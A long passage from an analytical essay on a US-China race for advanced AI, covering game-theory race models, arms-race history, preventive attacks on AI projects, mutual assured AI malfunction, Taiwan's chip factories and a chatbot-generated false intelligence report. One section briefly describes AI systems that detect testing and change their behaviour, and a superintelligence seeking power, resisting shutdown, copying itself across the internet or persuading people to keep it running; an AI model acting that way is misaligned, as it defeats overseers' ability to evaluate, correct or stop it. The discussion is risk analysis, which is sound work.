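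For example, if the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.8, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 without giving the rival a reason to overtake. The chance of disaster is then 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the rival's expected payoff would be 0.1 from staying behind and almost 0.3 from overtaking. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader could choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, it could take every precaution.

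These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Nobody can measure enmity on the model's scale, and real precautions do not slow progress by a fixed amount. But the model shows how two teams that both want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and that the race is safer when winning depends more on skill than on taking risks.

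They left out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Governments could come close to that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the thinking behind the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

### Is it safer to know how the rival is doing?

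Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both.

A team that knows it is weak may take more risks to make up for it. When everyone's capability is public, even a strong leader may take more risks because it can see a rival close behind. But disaster can be more likely when each team knows only its own capability. If the enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% in that case, compared with 67% when everyone's capability is public. The chance is still lowest, at 50%, when no team knows any capability, even its own.

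Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reached a different conclusion about secrecy. In their model, two companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. If the more advanced company gets ahead of the safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that risk is low, they race. When it is high, the leader pauses until safety research or the other company catches up. When it is moderate, either pattern can last. Secrecy makes pausing harder to sustain, because a company that hides its newest AI can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

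The results differ mainly because the players can do different things with the information. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so information only helps them decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond when a rival speeds up, which makes speeding up less tempting. Governments also make decisions over many years, so the second model seems closer to their situation, though Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

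### When racing is rational

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two countries that can each develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to build AGI receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to build it first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger.

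Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The countries can then expect these payoffs:

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both keep the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster, 26 for the slower | 44 for the faster, −4 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

When the cost c is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60, a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 40, neither country gains by accelerating first, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Racing is rational when c is below (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. Above that, cooperation is stable as long as both countries expect it.

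An open bid for domination would raise this dividing line. Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive because the second country eventually gets to use AGI too. But a country that expects its rival to subdue it may see coming second as a loss, which would make B negative. If B were −60, the dividing line would rise to 48, and racing would be rational even at a cost of 40.

The model also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger, so a country gains no safety by holding back once its rival is racing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a different assumption could change the countries' choices. In the original example, a country would hold back even while its rival raced if joining in added more than 24 to its own costs. Two careless projects are probably more dangerous than one, so the model may understate the value of restraint.

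Cooperation is easier while AGI is far away, because countries have more years to collect the ordinary benefits of a normal pace of progress. Suppose that each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, and that the cost is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, then for cooperation to hold, the normal pace has to bring a country about 1.6 more than accelerating would in each year before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50%, it has to bring 14 more. Governments that wait until AGI seems close may find it harder to agree to slow down.

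*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is more pessimistic. In its first model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they sabotage each other instead. Root finds that rivalry gets worse if the countries face the choice repeatedly, if AI might produce a "wonder weapon" or if one side might strike first. In Abraham and colleagues' model, by contrast, repetition can help, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. Root thinks cooperation may become possible once the countries account for dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its developers intend.

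In both RAND papers, cooperation therefore depends on how seriously governments take the shared danger. Governments may not take it seriously enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that defeat by a rival is an immediate threat, while the danger from misaligned AI is in the future. It argues that governments concerned mainly with their relative strength will cut safety to the minimum.

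### Did past arms races lead to wars?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics objected to how Wallace had counted wars and races. He treated each pair of countries separately, so many of his 26 cases of war came from the two world wars. He also measured a race by multiplying the two countries' rates of arming, so one country's rapid build-up could count as a race even if the other was hardly arming. In 1983 Paul Diehl recounted the cases, merging pairs that belonged to the same war and counting a race only when both sides were arming quickly. In his count, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a race ended in war, and 10 of the 13 wars happened without one.

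In the late 1990s, Susan Sample re-examined the disputed link between arms races and war. She found that mutual military build-ups made war more likely, though the link largely disappeared after 1945, possibly because of nuclear weapons.

These studies looked only at countries already in a dispute, so they would have missed cases where an arms race frightened two countries into avoiding disputes altogether. To address this, a 2005 study by Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, cited in *The Manhattan Trap*, looked at long-standing rivals whether or not they were in a dispute. It found that rivals in an arms race were more likely to have disputes and wars. This is evidence against the idea that arms races usually keep the peace.

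Countries also arm when they already expect to fight, so an arms race that comes before a war did not necessarily cause it. The years before 1914 show how hard it is to tell. Germany had in effect lost its naval race with Britain before the First World War began, and the immediate crisis was over the Balkans. But some historians give more weight to the race between armies, because German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat.

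Researchers usually identify arms races from military budgets, which might not reveal a race in AI because private companies do most of the spending. The main competitors also have nuclear weapons, so the period after 1945, when arms races were less strongly linked to war, is probably the better guide to how they will behave. That weaker link is somewhat reassuring, but less so if AI makes either side doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

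### Three dangers at once

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose a country to a "triple risk": a rival might overtake it, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI.

The first risk is that a state starts a race and loses it, since at most one side can win. An American government that raced to prevent a Chinese victory might provoke China into racing too, and then lose.

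Rendall and colleagues think a race could cause war partly through mistakes. It would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Because AI is hard to count, two governments could disagree about which of them was stronger. One might also have secretly hacked the other's weapons, and both might then go to war expecting to win. Because Taiwan has chip factories, a race would also add to the tension over the island, which China claims.

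AI could also help keep the peace. For example, it could monitor arms control agreements, and it might be less prone than people to errors caused by fear or anger. But a race might produce new weapons before governments learn to use AI in these ways.

The third risk is that an AI system has goals its developers did not intend, which could harm the winner of the race as much as everyone else. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but they cannot tell from this why a system behaves well. It may have the goals they want, or it may have learned that good behaviour earns a reward, and the difference may appear only in a new situation. Testing does not fully solve this problem, because some advanced systems can detect when they are being tested and change how they act.

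A superintelligence could be dangerous without hating people. More resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and being switched off would prevent it from achieving most of them, so it would have a reason to seek power and resist being shut down. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

A race makes this danger worse by leaving less time and money for safety research. It would also make it harder for rival countries to work together on the problem. Each new developer adds another chance of a bad decision. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them did. A 2020 study cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

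Experts disagree about how likely AI is to seek power. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that nobody could be extremely confident either way. They still think it would be foolish to ignore a danger that could end in human extinction.

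No country benefits when its rival loses control of AI, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research even with competitors. The United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

### Does a race defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is a reason not to race for it. An AI that could defeat any army would give rivals a reason to attack the project before it was finished. If the builders lost control of the AI, it could also defeat their own country's army. Even if they kept control, a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was supposed to protect.

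They consider three ways a country might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but the argument for racing assumes that governments do understand. The country might keep its project secret, but the project would probably be too big to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the country could not be confident of winning.

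Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries are in a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that nobody races but will race if it expects the others to. This matches the RAND example with the higher cost. Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* explains that mutual cooperation is stable in a stag hunt, as is mutual betrayal, whereas only mutual betrayal is stable in a prisoner's dilemma. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

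This reasoning assumes that governments care most about their own survival. A government that wanted to dominate the world might prefer a risky chance of victory to a safe agreement, and its rivals would have little reason to trust its promises. The argument is also less useful to a country whose rival has already started racing and refuses to stop.

### The case for racing

If a hostile state is going to build superintelligence whatever other countries do, then holding back may only help it get there first. Aschenbrenner worried that a dictatorship could use superintelligence to make its rule permanent. A careful country might also be less likely to lose control of AI than a reckless one, so everyone could be safer if the careful country won the race.

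Whether racing reduces the risk of disaster can depend on how the rival reacts. Suppose a careful country has a 30% chance of finishing first, and a 20% chance of losing control of its AI if it does. Its reckless rival has a 50% chance of losing control if it wins. The overall risk that the winner loses control is 41%. By racing, the careful country raises its chance of winning to 60%, but also raises its own risk of losing control to 30%. The overall risk falls to 38%. But if the rival responds by taking fewer precautions, so that its risk rises to 60%, the overall risk becomes 42%, slightly higher than without the race.

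Aschenbrenner's second argument is that a leader can use part of its lead to make AI safe. With a big enough lead, it could pause for several months and still be ahead. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this. At an enmity of 0.8, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain, from 0.25 to 0.5. But racing may also make the rivals more hostile. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.4 to 0.8, that level would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

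The leader would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. Amodei did call for slower development in September 2026 so that safety research could catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon supported the idea. But agreeing that the industry should slow down is easier than giving up a lead while a rival keeps going.

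The political scientist Sarah Kreps gives a different reason to move quickly. In a volume with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are unsure what their rivals have or intend to do. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period and give governments a shared understanding of the risks. AGI might then help them predict one another's behaviour and avoid misunderstandings.

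Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed itself is the danger. He argues that competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow more serious as AI becomes more capable.

They disagree partly about how much moving faster adds to the danger each year. If the uncertain period lasts ten years and carries a 3% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 26%. Shortening the period to five years reduces the total to about 14%. But if moving faster also doubles the annual risk to 6%, the total is about 27%, roughly the same as over the slower ten years.

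Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, but Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy. Governments could reduce the uncertainty she worries about without racing, by telling one another more about their AI programmes.

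## Would a rival attack to stop the leader?

A nuclear-armed rival probably would not openly attack another nuclear power to stop its AI programme, because an attack would risk nuclear war over a danger that might never arrive. Secret sabotage is much more likely. The risk of open war would rise if the rival's leaders believed that the programme was about to succeed and that their own country would not survive if it did.

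### Why a promise may not prevent war

War is wasteful, so both sides could usually do better by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fail to do so. A country that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to treat its rival fairly later, so the rival may prefer to fight now, even if each side knows how strong the other is. The same problem makes poor citizens doubt that a rich elite's concessions will last. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the danger of war comes when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising country to compensate its rival with concessions today.

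Suppose two states dispute a territory that brings its owner 1 unit of income a year. Both value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, so owning the territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. One state has a 60% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance from next year, when its rival will have better AI.

If a war settles the dispute permanently, fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the state, minus the cost of the war. To keep the peace, the rival can offer at most this year's whole income, which is 1. After that, the state can expect a share equal to its chance of winning, or 10% of each year's income, which is worth 0.9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9, and the state gains more by fighting if the war costs less than 4.1. The rival would promise a bigger share of later income to avoid a war, but the state has no reason to believe that promise.

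The result depends heavily on what the state expects to happen:

| Chance of winning from next year | Most that peace is worth | War pays if it costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls to 10% | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Falls to 55% | 5.95 | 0.05 |
| Has a 20% chance of falling to 10%, and otherwise stays at 60% | 5.5 | 0.5 |

A state has little reason to fight if it expects AI to change the balance of power slowly, or doubts that AI will change it at all.

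Nuclear weapons increase the losses from war far more. Suppose that the attacker's losses would be 1 in a conventional war, and that nuclear retaliation would add another 100, ten times the value of owning the territory forever. War is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 3.1%. If retaliation were certain, the attacker would lose 101, and no shift in power over this territory could justify the war.

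### What earlier attacks achieved

States have attacked one another's nuclear programmes for the reason Fearon describes. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. But the raid seems to have made Saddam Hussein more determined. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that Iraq had been drifting towards a bomb without a proper weapons programme, and that the attack led it to start a secret one. Iraq kept working on it until the Gulf War and UN inspectors ended it ten years later.

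The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. President John F. Kennedy's officials discussed air strikes and sabotage, and in 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in helping. A State Department analyst argued that a Chinese bomb would change little, because China would still be far weaker than the United States. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested a bomb the following month. American intelligence had expected a plutonium bomb, but this one used uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant might not have stopped the test.

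In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese-Soviet border, a Soviet diplomat asked what the Americans would do if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. The Soviet Union did not attack, even though China's arsenal was still small.

Stuxnet, malware reportedly built by the United States and Israel, damaged Iran's nuclear programme without bombs. It changed the speed of centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Experts disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed the programme by a year or two or hardly at all. The malware also spread to computers around the world, and security researchers found it and worked out what it did.

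In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Inspectors then lost track of much of the country's enriched uranium, and by March 2026 Iran and the United States were in conflict again.

At best, these attacks caused delays, and the countries attacked could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The decisions about China may be a better guide to how the United States, China or Russia would treat one another. In 1964 Johnson's advisers expected that the United States could tolerate a Chinese bomb, but a government that thought it could not tolerate a rival's superintelligence might decide differently.

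### How leaders' beliefs change the risk

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AGI could lead to a preventive war. According to a summary by Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, their answer depends on four variables:

1. What kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect, including how fast it will come and how long it will last.
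2. How well an attack would work.
3. What the attack would cost.
4. Whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway, or that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, because many things would have to go wrong at once. Leaders would have to believe both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the army, as earlier technologies did, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

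The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. In the example above, these beliefs move a government from the second or third row of the table to the first, even if the technology has not changed.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, another version of the study, has the same finding. One plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows that the technology works and may have new weapons that make an attack easier, while a state without it has to act on a guess. If so, the countries trying to catch up may be at greater risk of attack than the leader.

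Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that people who convince government leaders that AI will be immensely powerful may make an attack more likely. He does not think this settles whether they should stay quiet, because leaders who had never thought about the problem could also panic when a rival suddenly announced a breakthrough.

Uncertainty can either spur leaders on or restrain them, according to *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of a RAND paper on preventive action. David Frelinger, a researcher at RAND, says in its podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026) that countries behave unpredictably in this competition because it is all about expectations for the future.

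Games and exercises offer some evidence of how people might act on such expectations. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Government teams that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying AI that would transform the world, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises about how the American government should respond to AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

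RAND has also designed a game, Breakwater, specifically about attacks on a rival's AI. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game is meant to show when the United States or China might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND has played only early rounds and describes what it has learned as initial observations and hypotheses.

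Players may take risks that real leaders would not, because nobody dies in a game. The games are more useful for learning how an attack might happen than for estimating how likely one is.

### The fear of being "trampled"

In *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026), Patell and Guest consider what foreign governments might do if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI. They use "trampling" to mean an American attempt to use that advantage to undermine another country's survival. Trampling would be much worse for a government than losing a territory, so one that feared it might risk nuclear war to prevent it.

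The United States cannot easily make a convincing promise not to trample other countries. Its behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could no longer restrain it. Penalties that would deter it now might seem trivial if AI made it many times richer. Its intentions could also change, either because new people take office or because the same people find dominance more attractive once they could achieve it.

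Private ownership of the leading AI companies may not reassure other governments either. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

However, other governments will probably be unsure whether AI can provide a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, or whether it would use one to subdue them. A government that gave each of these a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would put its chance of being subdued at 12.5%. If the United States openly declared that it wanted to subdue that government, the last doubt would largely disappear and the chance would roughly double, to about 25%.

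In the earlier example, the fear of being trampled greatly raises the risk of nuclear retaliation that a state would accept. Suppose being trampled would be as bad for the state as nuclear retaliation, a loss of 100, and would happen next year. Suppose also that winning a war now would remove the danger, while losing would not. Without the fear of being trampled, the state would fight only if the chance of nuclear retaliation was below 3.1%. With a 12.5% chance of being trampled, it would accept a risk of retaliation of up to about 10%, and with a 25% chance, up to about 17%.

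The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a public declaration of hostile aims could make a preventive attack more likely, even if rivals learned nothing new about the technology from it. Even a frightened government can avoid war without fully trusting the leader if it is confident enough that waiting is safer than fighting. It might also wait because it expects to catch up eventually.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

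Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to use the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state considering an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and so would have no reason to try.

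The rivals could choose from measures of increasing severity:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing and how close it is to success.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil the work, for example by corrupting the data or code used to train the AI.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Aircraft or missiles destroy the data centres.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. They also suggest ways to make MAIM more stable, such as building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

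In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. In August the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's study of how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI. Stokes reportedly argued that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres behind a Chinese AGI, possibly before China had finished it. He recognised that such strikes could lead to a general war.

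Under MAIM, a government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the project succeeds, so it has to recognise the right moment. Nuclear deterrence doesn't require this, because a government can wait until it has been attacked before it retaliates.

### Would the threat work?

Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), soon criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. One of them later restated their main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

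China may be able to monitor American AI projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China has good spies, and that American AI projects probably lack the security to keep them out. But China also has more influential sceptics of the idea that language models will lead to superintelligence. It might have excellent information about an American project and still not believe it was dangerous. China would then not attack, but the threat of sabotage would not restrain the Americans either.

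Another objection is that no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. Responding to MAIM's critics later in 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja suggested a red line where AI takes over the work of improving AI, which they call an intelligence recursion. They argued that deterrence can work even when red lines are somewhat vague. Cold War deterrence did survive a good deal of vagueness, but a Soviet tank crossing into West Germany was much easier to recognise than a gradual rise in the share of research that AI does. METR found that AI already contributes a great deal at Anthropic while people still run the process, so a rival could argue either that the company was close to the line or that it was far from it.

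An attack might also achieve too little. The RAND critics argue that without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Even if one of them did, the other would keep its researchers and probably copies of its models. In the earlier example, a state that falls behind loses half of the territory's income every year. Preventing that loss for ever would be worth 4.5, but delaying it by two years only about 0.86. Defenders of MAIM can reply that a rival could repeat the sabotage. Repetition works better for secret sabotage than for missiles, because the victim may take a long time to notice it.

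The target can also make itself harder to attack. Burdette and Demelash recommend spreading AI development across many hardened data centres so that it does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly want the United States to prioritise resilience and avoiding disaster over winning the race. This conflicts with MAIM, which deters a bid for dominance only while projects remain easy to sabotage. If hardening works, an attack becomes less likely, but a state that wants to dominate the others has less to fear. A rival might also see hardening as preparation for a bid for dominance and attack before the work is finished.

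The most serious objection is that a limited strike could grow into the kind of war that MAIM was supposed to prevent, because a country that lost its data centres to missiles would be under great pressure to retaliate. The threat of attack may not even slow AI development, especially if a country thinks it can reach superintelligence before its rival attacks. That country would then have a reason to hurry and to hide its progress.

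Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply is that doing nothing is also dangerous, because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this leaves out the possibility of deliberately building trust. MAIM's defenders are right that a frightened government may attack whether or not the policy has a name, and that agreed rules might make its behaviour more predictable. But the milder measures are believable mainly because they do limited damage, and the severe measures that could do enough damage to matter might lead to nuclear war. MAIM therefore seems more likely to slow an AI project than to stop one.

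### Taiwan's chip factories

China could also try to slow American AI without attacking the United States. In 2023 RAND reported that almost all of the most advanced chips were made in Taiwan. The main producer, TSMC, has since started making advanced chips in Arizona, but American AI companies still depend heavily on Taiwan.

Lawfare, a website about national security and law, argues that the AI race gives China an extra reason to move against Taiwan. An attack might both achieve "reunification" and cut off America's supply of chips. Lawfare still expects political considerations to matter most in China's decision, which seems right, since China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there.

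Export controls have probably made China more tempted to attack Taiwan. When both China and the United States could buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would have hurt them both. Now that American controls deny many of those chips to China, China would lose less than the United States if the factories closed. China would be unlikely to gain working factories, because a war might wreck them and they need foreign machines, parts and software to keep running. But a state that is behind in a race can benefit from slowing its opponent, even if it captures nothing useful.

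A blockade of Taiwan would take time to have an effect, because chips that American companies had already installed would keep working. It would do little to stop a project that was months from success, but much more harm to one that needed several more years of new chips. If leaders in Beijing wanted to use Taiwan to stop an American superintelligence, they would have to act early, when they were least certain that anyone could build one.

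The same factories may also protect Taiwan, because countries that depend on them have a reason to prevent an attack. People call this protection Taiwan's "silicon shield". Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield by giving the United States a greater interest in Taiwan's security. The Wall Street Journal commentary *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026), published before a summit between Trump and Xi, argues that a country determined to win the AI race cannot let its main rival control the industry the race depends on.

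If American leaders accept that argument, China has to expect a stronger response to an attack, which should make it more cautious. But the argument also makes a failure of deterrence more dangerous. A crisis over Taiwan that began for political reasons would be harder to settle if Washington believed it would lose the AI race by losing the island, and Beijing believed it would lose the race by leaving the island alone.

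## Could AI systems start a war that no government chose?

AI could help start a war that neither side wanted, mainly by giving leaders false information or too little time to check it. Unlike the deliberate preventive attacks discussed above, this kind of war would begin with a mistake, or with a small fight that seemed low-risk and then grew. In the best-known near misses, people doubted the machine in time, but armies are adopting AI partly to make decisions faster, which could leave less time for such doubts.

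### False alarms and false reports

False information helped start wars long before AI. In May 1967 Soviet officials told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on the Syrian border. An Egyptian general went to look and found nothing unusual, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent his army into Sinai anyway. Israel attacked three weeks later.

Machines can also raise false alarms. Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, computers at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm because ground radar showed nothing, he did not trust the new satellites, and he thought the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites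 had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames.

The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be too strong. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for radar to confirm the attack. But they were nervous. Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Petrov later said he had been only about 50% sure that the alarm was false.

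A chatbot can produce a false alarm that reads as a plausible explanation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes such a case. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. Forces prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were in the air when more experienced analysts checked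 the underlying information and found the mistake.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were airborne. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". But Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the public evidence cannot show whether the operation would have led to a clash. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that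 inspection, especially if somebody had opened fire.

Even an accurate system mostly produces false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose an AI system checks 10,000 ships, one of which is carrying nuclear components. It detects the real cargo 99% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ships. It will flag about 100 innocent ships, so a flagged ship has about a 1% chance of carrying the components. If a second, independent check with the same accuracy also flagged the ship, the chance would rise to about 50%. Running the same system again might add nothing, because it could repeat its mistake.

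False information can also make leaders doubt true information. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, warned in August that people with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). If a rival's president said on video that his forces had fired a missile by accident, a government that had seen many convincing fakes might not believe him in time.

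### Decisions too fast for people

Some strategists fear a "flash war", in which two countries' automated weapons react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene. Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way on 6 May 2010, helping to push American share prices down by more than 5% within minutes. Prices soon recovered after the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds. Nobody has the authority to pause two hostile armies the way an exchange can pause all its traders.

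Nobody has reported such a chain reaction between armed forces. A more immediate danger is that leaders will have less time to think. In October 1962 President Kennedy and his advisers spent nearly a week discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba before he announced his response. Several of them at first favoured air strikes, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to use AI to organise incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the plan's priorities is to connect nuclear command systems to the same network. American and Chinese leaders have both said that people should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and connecting the systems does not mean giving that decision to AI. But a president with ten minutes to respond would depend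 heavily on what the system showed.

The Soviet Union automated more of the process. Its "dead hand" system, officially called Perimeter, entered service in 1985. Accounts differ on the details, but people who worked on it described roughly this procedure:

1. In a crisis, the country's leaders switch the system on.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes of light, tremors and radiation.
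3. If the sensors detect an attack, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the military leadership. If it can, the leaders stay in control.
4. If it cannot, a few duty officers in a deep bunker receive the authority to retaliate.
5. If they decide to do so, they launch special rockets that fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

People switched the system on, machines detected the attack, and people made the final decision before machines passed on the order. The designers considered a fully automatic version, but the Soviet Union did not adopt it.

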